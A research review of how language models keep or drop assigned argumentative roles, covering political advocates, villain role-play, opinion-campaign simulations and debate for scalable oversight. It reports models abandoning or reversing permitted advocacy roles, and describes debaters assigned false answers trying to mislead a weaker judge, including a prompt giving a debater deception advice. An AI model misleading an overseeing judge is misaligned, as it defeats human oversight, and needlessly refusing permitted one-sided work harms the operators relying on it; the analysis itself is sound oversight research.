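He doesn't print the equivalent counts for Claude, but they follow from his metrics. Claude's Expected Drift Distance of 0.993 over 150 texts means 149 steps of drift in total. Dividing that by twice its Role Drift Index of 0.810 gives

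$$\frac{149}{2 \times 0.810} \approx 92 \text{ failures}.$$

An abandonment counts as one step and a reversal as two. Claude's 92 failures added up to 149 steps, 57 more than if all of them had been abandonments, so Claude reversed its role 57 times and abandoned it 35 times. The same calculation works for every condition.

| Statements and fact-checker | Claude abandoned | Claude reversed | Mistral abandoned | Mistral reversed |
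|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Gemini | 35 (23%) | 57 (38%) | 33 (23%) | 15 (10%) |
| English, Perplexity | 41 (27%) | 42 (28%) | 49 (33%) | 12 (8%) |
| German, Gemini | 50 (33%) | 28 (19%) | 37 (25%) | 11 (7%) |
| German, Perplexity | 56 (37%) | 45 (30%) | 31 (21%) | 16 (11%) |

In the first row, reversals make up 62% of Claude's failures and 31% of Mistral's. In the third row, the shares are 36% and 23%. On the German statements, most of Claude's failures were abandonments, whichever fact-checker was used. Both models fail in both ways, but in different proportions.

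The difference is still large for anyone choosing an advocate. In each condition, Claude argued against the statement at least 2.5 times as often as Mistral. In the first row, both models went neutral in 23% of their texts, so the whole 28-point gap in adherence comes from reversals.

The difference would be smaller under the less plausible of Dietrich's two breakdowns of Claude's English texts, which implies that reversals made up about 34% of Claude's failures, compared with 31% of Mistral's.

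### What thirty statements can show

Dietrich checks each gap with a two-proportion *z*-test, which compares the size of the gap with the variation expected from chance. In one common form, with adherence rates $p_M$ for Mistral and $p_C$ for Claude and $n$ texts from each,

$$z = \frac{p_M - p_C}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_M(1-p_M)}{n} + \dfrac{p_C(1-p_C)}{n}}}.$$

By convention, a value above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. The test treats the 150 texts as independent, but they come from five runs on each of 30 statements, and repeated runs on one statement provide less evidence than runs on different statements.

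How much this matters depends on how similar the runs on one statement are. If $\rho$ is the correlation between them, 150 texts carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{150}{1 + 4\rho}$$

independent ones. With no correlation, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 150. If all five runs always agree, it is 30. The table gives *z* at both extremes. These values are a recalculation from Dietrich's published rates and do not appear in his paper.

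| Comparison | *z* with 150 observations | *z* with 30 observations |
|---|---|---|
| English, Gemini: 39% v 67% | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| English, Perplexity: 45% v 59% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| German, Gemini: 48% v 68% | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| German, Perplexity: 33% v 69% | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Claude in German, Gemini v Perplexity: 48% v 33% | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Dietrich's version of the test pools the two rates before estimating the variation. This lowers the largest values slightly (2.3 becomes 2.2, and 3.0 becomes 2.8) but doesn't move any of them across the 1.96 threshold.

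In the worst case, then, only two of Mistral's four leads remain significant, and the fact-checker's effect on Claude is not significant. The claim that the provider matters for Claude but not for Mistral is weaker still, because it requires comparing a 15-point fall with a 1-point rise. That comparison gives a *z* of about 2.1 if all the texts are independent and 0.9 in the worst case.

For Claude's English texts, the worst case is close to the truth. If the labels of a statement's five runs differ at all, its entropy is at least 0.50. Claude's average was 0.217, so all five runs must have got the same label on at least 17 of the 30 statements. In German, Claude's average was 0.683, so its runs varied far more and each one added more information. The worst-case figure of 1.2 for the German provider effect is therefore probably too pessimistic, though 2.7 is too optimistic.

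A better analysis would also use the fact that both models received the same 30 statements. The test above treats the two sets of results as unrelated samples, so it allows for the chance that one model got easier statements, which couldn't happen here. If Dietrich subtracted Claude's adherence from Mistral's on each statement and tested the 30 differences, the difficulty shared by both models would cancel out.

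The German comparison with Gemini's fact-checks shows how much pairing could help. Suppose that each model always gave the same answer on a given statement, and that Claude kept its role on 14 of the 30 statements and Mistral on 20. If Claude's 14 were all among Mistral's 20, the models would differ on six statements, all in Mistral's favor. If neither model were better, the probability that all six differences would favor the same model is about 3%, so the gap would be significant even though the unpaired *z* is 1.6. But if the models failed on different statements, each would keep its role on some where the other didn't, and pairing would help little.

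The breakdown by type of statement hints at which of these applies. In German, both models did best on economic and social policy and worst on the ideologically charged statements, which favours a paired test. But in English, Claude did worst on the ideologically charged statements, while Mistral did worst on economic and social policy. Dietrich has the results for each statement, so he could run the paired test without generating new texts.

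Repeated runs give a good measure of how the two models handle these 30 statements. But choosing an advocate for a live system means predicting its behaviour on new statements, and 30 more statements would have helped with that far more than 30 more runs.

### Mistral as advocate and judge

Mistral Large labelled all the texts, including its own, which is a measurement problem that a larger sample would not fix. It also merged the fact-checks that the advocates read. Dietrich chose it as the classifier because it is not an advocate in the production pipeline and so does not judge its own texts there. In the comparison with Claude, it does judge its own texts, and there are no human labels that could reveal a bias.

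One possible bias is that Mistral recognises and favours its own style. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, found that political analyses like those in TRUST still reveal which model wrote them after its name is removed. A small trained classifier identified Mistral's texts without error on 24 new statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given 40 labelled examples, identified the model family almost every time. Without examples, it recognised 79% of its own texts, 97% of Gemini's and 44% of Mistral's, while Meta's Llama 3.3 did no better than guessing. Dietrich didn't test Mistral as a judge of authorship, so it is unclear whether Mistral can recognise its own writing, or would rate it more favourably if it could.

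The Mistral classifier might favour Mistral's texts without recognising them as its own. "Charitable" is a vague instruction, and two copies of one model are likely to interpret it in the same way, so the classifier may be more likely to label Mistral's assessments charitable. Claude might interpret charity more strictly, putting an honest account of a statement's faults before the sympathetic reading, and could score lower because of that order.

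The amount of labelling error that would remove the gap differs between conditions. On the English statements with Perplexity's fact-checks, the two models would have had the same adherence if 11 of the 89 Mistral texts labelled charitable were not charitable and 11 of the 83 Claude texts labelled not charitable were. An error rate of about one in eight for each model is believable for a subjective label. The widest gap, in German with Perplexity, would need errors in about a quarter of the corresponding texts. A bias that large seems less likely, but nobody has measured it. Most of the uncertainty could be resolved if two people labelled a hundred texts without knowing which model wrote them. Using a second classifier from another company would be even cheaper.

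### Even-handedness in other models

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with a similar weakness and a partial remedy. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, mostly American. Each pair asked for the same kind of work from opposite sides, such as a case for Republican healthcare policy and one for Democratic policy. Tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. A model scored well for even-handedness on a pair if it helped with both requests in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence.

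Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. Anthropic also had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on 92% of the even-handedness ratings. Human graders in a similar exercise had agreed on 85%. The two graders' overall even-handedness scores for the models correlated at 0.86. This makes it unlikely that Claude blatantly favored its own answers, though two models can overlook the same flaws.

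Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the first four about equal. Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of requests, so it was evidently willing to write for either political side when asked. A general refusal to take sides therefore can't explain Claude's 39% in TRUST, unless Sonnet 4.6 was very different from Sonnet 4.5.

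But a model can be even-handed without keeping to its assigned role. If it put the same number of reservations into both essays, it could score perfectly while arguing poorly for either side. Anthropic separately counted how often models acknowledged opposing views, and Opus 4.1 did so most, in 46% of its answers. That is probably good in a chatbot answering a voter's question, but an advocate who does it in a debate helps the other side.

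Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes gave a pair of answers a good rating when one was neutral and helpful in tone but didn't do what the prompt asked. In a debate system, giving that answer would count as abandoning the role.

The set-up also favoured some models. Anthropic ran its own models with the system prompt from its public chat service, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that these prompts can make an appreciable difference. A developer who uses Claude in a debate system writes a different prompt, so the published score may not apply.

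### Playing villains

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Moral RolePlay, a benchmark that tests how well models play characters of different moral types. It uses 800 characters from existing fiction, with 200 at each of four levels: moral paragons such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey, the cruel boy king in *Game of Thrones*. The model received the character's profile and a scene, and was told that it was an expert actor and should stay in character.

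Language models then looked for inconsistencies between the performance and the profile and gave each one between 1 and 5 penalty points. The character's score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T,$$

where $D$ is the sum of the penalties, $D_m$ is the largest single penalty and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks.

In one scene, Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, tries to talk her way into King Erawan's tower. GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had her probe for weaknesses with calculated smiles and lost 4 points for one lapse. Claude Opus 4.1, with its reasoning mode on, had her give away a secret and shout insults, and lost 5 and 3 points. If Maeve spoke five times in each version, the formula would give GLM's version 3.35 and Claude's 1.25.

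Averaged over all models, the score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the fall (0.43 of 0.59 points) came between flawed but good characters and egoists, so models had trouble even with characters who were selfish but not villains. Turning on a model's reasoning mode didn't improve the score.

GLM-4.6 scored highest of 18 entries at playing villains, with 2.96. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came tenth with 2.56, although it had the highest score for flawed but good characters, 3.37. Claude Opus 4.1 came sixteenth. Yi and colleagues attribute results like these to safety training, and regard the Claude family as the clearest example because of its reputation for strict training. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max came below every Claude model, and Yi and colleagues don't show that either was trained more strictly than Claude.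 They also didn't compare versions of one model with more and less safety training, which would test the explanation directly.

The bonus for long dialogues may also have affected the ranking. Only 0.63 points separate first place from last, and a model that gave each villain about four more turns without further lapses would gain 0.60 points.

Villain scores also don't measure whether a model stays on its assigned side, which is what a debate needs. Claude's Maeve failed because she was crude, but her hostility did not weaken. A critic that attacked a business plan as crudely would be a poor critic, but it would still oppose the plan.

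Four models appear in both tests. The Claude figures come from runs without the optional reasoning mode. In Anthropic's test, Gemini ran at its lowest reasoning setting and Grok 4 ran with reasoning on.

| Model | Even-handedness | Villain score | Villain rank (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 2.75 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 2.54 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 2.48 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 2.56 | 10 |

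Gemini leads both lists, but the order of the other models changes. Sonnet 4.5 is last of the four in one and second in the other. The margins are small enough that all these differences may be due to chance. Neither test included a Mistral model, so neither can confirm or refute Mistral's lead in TRUST. Claude's middling results as a villain are loosely consistent with Dietrich's findings, but its willingness to argue both sides of political questions doesn't fit them well.

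### What developers say about arguing a side

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules for model behavior both allow a model to argue for a view it doesn't hold. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, not to performative ones, which both parties know are not the speaker's own view. If a user asks for a persuasive essay or a list of counterarguments, Claude is not lying when it writes one that doesn't reflect its views, though it may add a note saying so.

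On political topics, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information by default and to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Operators, the developers who build products on Claude, can turn off the balanced default, and Anthropic gives one-sided material for debate practice as an example. It therefore seems clearly within the rules to assign Claude one side of a debate.

TRUST's charitable advocate is less clear-cut, because it assesses and scores a statement rather than writing a speech for it. The Symmetric Prompt includes an instruction to acknowledge contradictions "honestly". Claude could reasonably treat such an assessment as a sincere assertion, fully subject to the honesty rules. That might explain why a model that would write a persuasive essay on tariffs won't give a charitable assessment of the claim that they protect workers.

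Claude's training may push it in the same direction. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded its models for traits such as not producing "rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views" and explaining several perspectives instead of defending only one. A model with these traits should become neutral when asked to take a side. But that doesn't predict the results on the ideologically charged English statements, where Dietrich's metrics imply that Claude argued against the statement in 26 of 50 texts and was neutral in only 15.

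Either a commitment to factual accuracy, if the fact-checks were damning, or a political lean could produce those reversals. Nearly all ten statements are positions associated with the American right, such as ending diversity programmes, requiring photo ID for voting and restricting asylum. Dietrich's results can't separate the two explanations because there were no matching statements from the left. Paired statements of the kind Anthropic used would make it possible to separate them.

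OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists two relevant headings from one version, "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are user-level rules, which rank below instructions from developers. Much like Anthropic's rules, they make objectivity the default and allow advocacy on request. If published rules determined how well models keep their roles, we would expect Claude and OpenAI's models to behave alike as advocates. Dietrich's study can't test this because it never gave GPT-5.2 the charitable role.

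The rules may therefore explain Claude's behaviour, but they don't explain Mistral's. Dietrich could test this explanation by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the reader knows the assessment is one-sided and will see two others beside it. If Claude had been treating its assessments as sincere, its adherence should rise, while Mistral's might not. Newer versions of both models have come out since he ran his comparison, so he would first have to measure their adherence with the old prompt.

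## Agents told which side of a public controversy to argue

TRUST's advocates had to assess a statement, so a model could treat its assessment as its sincere opinion. In Nasim and Fay's simulation, the proponent and the challenger were openly meant to persuade. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 5, a later model in the same line as the model used for TRUST's charitable advocate. It argued either side of an open question fairly reliably. On settled questions, it often argued for the side the evidence supported, regardless of the side it was assigned.

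### Two campaigns and eight claims

Each of the thirty agents has a made-up age, occupation and writing style. Each agent writes a short opinion on the claim and rewrites it every round, after reading the opinions of the four agents it follows. Nasim and Fay assigned the starting attitudes because the agents in a pilot all hedged when they chose their own. More agents start out rejecting the claim than accepting it, and the mix is the same for all eight claims.

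A campaign lasts 25 rounds, followed by 8 rounds without messages. Each campaigner can make up to 250 deliveries, each of which shows one message to one agent. Before writing a message, the campaigner receives its own previous message and five opinions from the population. Nasim and Fay tested every claim with both campaigners, with each one alone, and with neither.

Two other models took measurements without affecting the runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 converted each written opinion into a number from −1 (full rejection of the claim) to +1 (full acceptance), and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano rated the quality of the campaign messages. Nasim and Fay don't name the model they used for the population.

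### Checking the side of each message

Quality ratings can't show whether a debater has changed sides, since a clear and well-sourced rebuttal of the claim would score highly even if the proponent wrote it. Nasim and Fay therefore used a blind classifier to sort every campaign message by whether it argued for the claim, argued against it or took no position. They included two anchor sentences whose side they already knew in each batch, and discarded the batch if the classifier put either one on the wrong side.

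| Claim | Status | What the campaigners argued |
|---|---|---|
| The MMR vaccine causes autism | clearly false | Proponent: 97% of messages argued that the claim is false |
| 5G networks harm human health | clearly false | Proponent: 7% asserted the claim, 55% hedged |
| Approved GM foods pose distinctive health risks | mostly false | Both sides argued their briefs in 76–100% of messages |
| Remote work reduces productivity | contested | Same |
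| Social media is a principal cause of the rise in adolescent mental-health problems | contested | Same |
| Economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions | contested | Same |
| Nuclear power is the safest large-scale electricity source | well supported | Challenger: 22% argued for the claim |
| Vaccination has substantially reduced child mortality | well supported | Challenger: 58% argued for the claim |

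The anchor sentences test whether the classifier confuses the two sides, but not how well it handles a message that concedes the main point and then attacks a detail. No human readers checked its labels. The messages are also not fully independent. Each claim has roughly 800 or more proponent messages, but for most claims these come from only 32 runs, and if a campaigner refuses in round 1, that refusal is part of its input in round 2.

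In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) give some idea of how reliable such labels are. They asked models to talk a simulated user into a belief and had GPT-4o label each message as an attempt to persuade or not, with a separate check for refusals. On a sample that deliberately included hard cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human labellers 84% of the time. They also had five models label the same opening messages on extremely harmful topics, and the share labelled as attempts ranged from 56% to 65%. Errors of this size would not overturn the MMR result, but they could easily change the 55% figure for hedging on 5G.

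Models are even less reliable when the assigned stance specifies how strongly to agree or disagree. In *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), nine models wrote arguments for a set stance on 112 debate propositions, such as raising fuel tax. A second call to the same model then classified the text's stance on a five-point scale. With GPT-5.4, the result matched the assigned stance in 99.6% of cases for "agree strongly" and 98.2% for "disagree strongly", but in only 14.7% for "agree" and 13.6% for "disagree". On fuel tax, the second call tended to classify moderate arguments as strong ones.

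The figures for strong stances, which a debate usually needs, are consistent with Claude's high adherence on contested claims. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did less well, with "disagree strongly" preserved in only 51.5% of cases. Some of the loss may come from how the text was read rather than how it was written. A small comparison with human readers, on a single proposition, suggested that both steps contribute.

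### Opinion followed the evidence

To measure a campaign's effect, Nasim and Fay compared each run with a matching run that had the same network, agents and starting attitudes but no campaign. If $\bar{x}_t$ is the population's average stance after round $t$, the proponent's advantage is

$$A_t = \bar{x}_t - \bar{x}_t^{\text{no campaign}}.$$

This comparison was necessary because the population's average stance shifted even when nobody campaigned, falling by 0.15 on MMR and rising by 0.15 on vaccination and child mortality. On MMR, this drift made up about two fifths of the total fall when both campaigners were active. That implies a total fall of about 0.38, of which the campaigns accounted for about 0.23.

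On the three false claims, no campaign left the population more accepting than it would have been without one. On the two well-supported claims, every campaign raised acceptance, even when the challenger worked alone. Its campaign against the nuclear safety claim raised acceptance by 0.08, and its campaign against the vaccine claim raised it by 0.21. The two campaigners pushed opinion in opposite directions only on the three contested claims. Nasim and Fay conclude that the changes followed how well the evidence supported each claim more closely than they followed the campaigner's role.

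Most of the vaccine challenger's messages argued for vaccination, so the other agents encountered hardly any vaccine misinformation. Without the message check, a researcher might take the MMR result as evidence that language-model agents resist such misinformation, or that it backfires.

Dropped roles don't explain all of the pattern, though. On GM food, the proponent did argue its side, and its advantage peaked around round 4 but was back to zero by the end of the quiet rounds. There the population really did resist a campaign. (Nasim and Fay write in their main text that no effect faded in the quiet rounds, but their appendix describes this fading for both GM food and 5G.)

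The nuclear power result is harder to explain. Nasim and Fay attribute much of the challenger's positive effect to its messages supporting the claim, but those were only 22% of the total. This explanation works only if most of the other messages took no position, or if the attacks had little effect. The population's model may also have responded to attacks on nuclear power by restating the case for it. Nasim and Fay could test this by making the challenger rewrite each message until the classifier labeled it an attack on the claim. Any remaining rise in acceptance would then come from the population.

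### Knowledge or safety training

Claude may have refused to argue that MMR causes autism because it represents the claim as false. Or Anthropic may have trained it not to produce health misinformation, in which case it might refuse even without representing the claim as true or false. All three false claims in the simulation concern health, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. Dietrich's role overrides in TRUST are similarly ambiguous.

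The other results hint at different explanations. The challenger on nuclear power sometimes dropped its role even though the claim is mainly about energy, which favours knowledge as the explanation. But Claude abandoned the false side much more often on whether MMR causes autism than on whether vaccination reduced child mortality, where the facts are at least as well established. This favours training, since the autism myth is an obvious target for a misinformation policy. However, a challenger on child mortality can honestly credit clean water and better nutrition for part of the fall, while an MMR proponent has no comparable argument. Claude may keep arguing a false side as long as it can find something defensible to write.

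Neither explanation easily accounts for the claim about GM food, which Claude argued for even though it is about health and mostly false. However, its wording is softer, since a food can pose a "distinctive" risk without being dangerous overall.

Kowal and colleagues provide evidence that knowledge alone isn't enough to make a model drop a role. Most of their models tried to persuade the user of conspiracy theories, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Llama 3.1 8B refused some of them. At least some of the other models probably also knew the theories were false. All of the four except Llama also refused some controversial topics, many of which have no settled answer. Differences in training explain both results better than differences in knowledge do. But these models are older than Claude Sonnet 5, so the results don't establish why it behaved as it did.

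Nasim and Fay could add well-known, harmless falsehoods unrelated to health, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If the proponent argued for the Great Wall claim but not the MMR claim, knowledge of the facts couldn't be the whole explanation. They could also vary the instructions. The debate prompts in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) forbid an agent to concede or abandon its stance, and such a ban might keep the proponent arguing its assigned side on 5G even if it failed on MMR.

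### Agents with a party

Many simulations give an agent a political identity instead of a claim to defend. This is a weaker assignment, because a Republican may change their mind about gun control and still be a Republican. But it lets researchers study whether an agent that leaves its starting position moves towards the other agents or towards the position the model would take without an assigned identity.

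Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, tried to measure the second possibility directly. They included a default agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American", alongside Republican and Democrat agents. The agents debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and regularly rated how serious each problem was from 0 to 10, without seeing one another's ratings or their own earlier ones. The main results come from a version of GPT-3.5, and two small open models behaved similarly.

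The default agent hardly moved, while the partisans moved towards it. On every topic except illegal immigration, the default agent started closer to the Democrat, so the Republican made most of the concessions. The partisans also moved in the same direction when the default agent was absent, which suggests that the shift was not just compromise within a group of three. Stronger evidence comes from debates between two Republicans, in which both became more moderate even though neither had an opponent to compromise with.

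Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model's leaning without changing the agents' identities. They collected 20 answers from a Republican agent to each of 100 political questions and trained the open model Mistral 7B on them. When they repeated the debates with the trained model, all the agents, including the Democrat, rated climate change as less serious than before and illegal immigration as more serious. This is strong evidence that a model's leaning influences the views its agents express. The influence isn't always towards the truth, since the agents' ratings of climate change moved away from the scientific consensus.

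However, the ratings came from a survey outside the debate, so an agent could have rated climate change as serious and still argued the Republican case. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, instead used Mistral 7B to rate each debate message from 1 to 7 for agreement with a position, such as strict gun control. A Republican and a Democrat tried to win over a neutral agent in ten rounds of debate, and five models took turns playing all three.

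Again, the Republicans moved towards the other two, while the Democrats and the neutral agents stayed near their starting positions. In a debate about whether a city should allow a large factory that would bring jobs but increase emissions, the Republican agreed more and more that the city should reject it. The Republicans drifted even though, in interviews before the debates, the detailed Republican personas had given answers that matched their politics at least 89% of the time.

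Some of the drift may come from the instructions. The template for the detailed personas includes an internal conflict that the character "sometimes" struggles with, and the closing prompt asked agents to reflect any shifts in opinion. The Republican agents moved further from their opening position when they were told the debate was ending. Bandaru and colleagues interpret this as the model reverting to views from its training, but the agents may have been following the closing prompt. The instructions can't easily explain why the Democratic agents moved so much less, because their personas followed the same template.

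Bandaru and colleagues disagree with Taubenfeld and colleagues about whether like-minded agents radicalize each other. Both found that pairs of agents from the same party did not. But when Bandaru and colleagues added a neutral agent, two Republican agents became more extreme on illegal immigration, and two Democratic agents did so on gun violence and abortion. Without the neutral agent, one of the two Republican agents typically ignored its persona and became a contrarian. Perhaps a model that has to "debate" takes the opposing side when no other agent does. If so, the debate format can make an agent abandon its role.

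### Moving towards the other agents

In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024), groups of five GPT-3.5 agents with different nationalities discussed survey questions about international relations. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion. Baltaji and colleagues had already excluded agents whose first answers didn't fit their nationality, so every agent in the experiment had taken on its role at the start.

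Many agents changed their first answer. An agent that disagreed with the other four changed its answer in 53% of cases, and when all five started with different answers, 81% of agents changed. But 29% also changed when all five started in agreement, so at least some of the changes were probably noise rather than peer influence. A control without peers would have measured that noise.

The first speaker sometimes gave a different opinion from its private answer after learning only which nationalities were in the group. Baltaji and colleagues describe this as conformity to perceived peer pressure. They also suggest a more mechanical explanation: the other nationalities are part of the text the model continues, so they can influence its output just as its own assigned nationality does.

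Agents told to debate and stand firm spoke as a member of another nationality in 3.12% of messages, compared with 0.26% for agents told to collaborate. The share of final answers that matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything in the discussion also rose, from 8.85% to 15.59%. These answers might reflect the model's own opinion, but Baltaji and colleagues couldn't check because they had no agent without a nationality.

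None of these studies compared its agents with people in the same discussion. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) did so with 2,788 Americans, who discussed 107 controversial topics in 697 groups of four. Each participant gave a private opinion on a six-point scale, chatted with each of the other three in turn, posted short public messages and gave a final private opinion. The researchers then gave each language-model agent one person's demographic details and initial opinion, and had the agents hold the same discussions. Neither the people nor the agents had to defend a side.

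They measured convergence by the change in the spread of opinion within each group:

$$\Delta\text{SD} = \text{SD}_{\text{end}} - \text{SD}_{\text{start}}.$$

People's opinions moved slightly closer together, by 0.08 in public and 0.10 in private. Those of agents running on Llama 3.1 8B converged more, by 0.18 and 0.34. Both people and agents moved towards their chat partner's opinion, but the agents did so more strongly. One participant thought that mainstream news was biased and still thought so at the end, while the corresponding agent announced "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

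Training the model on the human conversations reduced its convergence to 0.11 in public and 0.06 in private, so training can reduce excessive agreement. But training on ordinary discussions might also make an advocate change position as often as people do, which would still be too often for the role.

The stronger response to a partner suggests that the agents moved towards each other. But a model with a moderate leaning of its own would also narrow the spread of opinions, by drawing everyone in from the extremes. Nasim and Fay's runs without campaigns help to separate these effects, because they track the average opinion as well as its spread. The average moved towards the side that the evidence favoured, up on some claims and down on others. The variance fell by 29% to 45% on every claim, and the size of the fall had little to do with how far the average moved.

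A model's knowledge and its tendency to agree with other agents can push an assigned opponent in the same direction or in opposite directions. Both would push it to concede when it has to attack a true claim that the other agents accept. If the other agents have agreed on something false, the model's knowledge should help the opponent keep disagreeing.

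## Debaters assigned the wrong answer

Some debate systems need an agent that will argue for something false. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, which is known as scalable oversight. Two equally capable systems defend opposing answers before a less capable judge, either a person or another model. The judge may be unable to find the answer alone but able to follow an argument about it. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater trained to win should learn to tell the truth, because its opponent will expose any falsehood.

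In most of the experiments below, researchers prompt existing chat models without training them further. They typically assign one debater the right answer to a question and the other a wrong answer, so one model in every debate has to defend something false.

A supervisor learns something new from the judge's verdict only if the debater assigned the wrong answer tries to win. If that debater admits its answer is wrong, the judge will choose the right one, but only because a model volunteered the truth. A supervisor who could count on that could ask the model directly. Debate is meant for cases where a model might mislead its supervisor, and a debater that concedes provides no evidence about those cases.

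### Debates about a hidden text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for three rounds, one for the right answer and one for the most tempting wrong answer. The judge couldn't read the story, but software marked quotations as verified if they matched the text. The debaters' prompts differed only in the answer they had to defend.

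Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues alone for an assigned answer and the judge asks it questions. They assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to ordinary chatbot use, where a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

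| Help for the judge | Human judges | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The debaters, consultants and model judge in these results were all OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose wrongly. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence, but in 67% of the failed debates the debater with the right answer gave poor quotations. So some debaters assigned the wrong answer argued well enough to win.

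Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. They had a model write up to 32 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to convince the judge. They measured the result with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

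In debate, models had higher ratings when they defended the right answer. As they became more persuasive, this advantage grew and judges became more accurate. In consultancy, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate, because selecting for persuasiveness helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at defending right answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so the wrong side had more room to improve.

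### Concessions and judge accuracy

Debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded, even when the prompt forbade it. Khan and colleagues call this a "self-defeating bias" and attribute it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which they say promotes honesty. RLHF uses people's ratings of a model's answers to shape its later behaviour. They don't report how often debaters conceded overall, but rewording a small part of the consultant prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of all questions.

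In one failed attempt, the researchers gave the debater with the wrong answer advice on how to deceive. Judge accuracy improved, but this was misleading because the debater was usually admitting that its answer was wrong. They therefore recommend choosing prompts by Elo rating instead of judge accuracy, since giving up lowers a debater's Elo rating but raises judge accuracy.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the problem. Suppose a judge picks the right answer in 70% of debates when both sides argue in earnest. Now suppose the debater with the false answer concedes in 30 of 100 debates, and the judge gets all of those right. Of the other 70, the judge gets 70%, or 49, right. The total is 79, so accuracy has risen by nine points although the judge is no better at spotting falsehoods. In general, if $a$ is the judge's accuracy in contested debates and $c$ is the share of debates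 with a concession, the measured accuracy is

$$A = c + (1-c)\,a.$$

A reader can calculate $a$ from $A$ and $c$, but the result may underestimate the judge's accuracy against an opponent who never conceded, because debaters probably concede most often when their answer is obviously false. If the judge would have got 27 of the 30 conceded debates right anyway, its accuracy against such an opponent would be 76%, and the concessions would have added only three points. Counting concessions is therefore a good start, but to find the true figure, researchers have to get the debaters to argue those 30 cases.

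Khan and colleagues reduced concessions partly by choosing questions about long stories, which contain many passages that seem to support a wrong answer and that a debater can quote. In MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, a persuasive case for a wrong answer can be very hard to construct. Debaters on MMLU questions often conceded or pointed out the errors in their own solutions, and rewriting the prompts didn't stop them. The 76% and 88% in the table come from questions on which a wrong answer is unusually easy to defend.

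However, concessions are unlikely to explain the main result. Picking the most persuasive of several drafts should discard most concessions, because they are rarely persuasive. If concessions had produced most of the accuracy in debate, accuracy should have fallen as the selection became stricter, but it rose in debate and fell only in consultancy.

### When the model picks a side

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and four models of varying strength served as judges. When sides were assigned, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every type of task. However, Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the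 wrong answer half the time.

Beating a judge that answers alone is a harder test for debate. Debate did so when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, except with the weakest judge. On text questions where the debaters and judge had the same information, debate helped little or not at all, and it lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy when that model judged its own debates.

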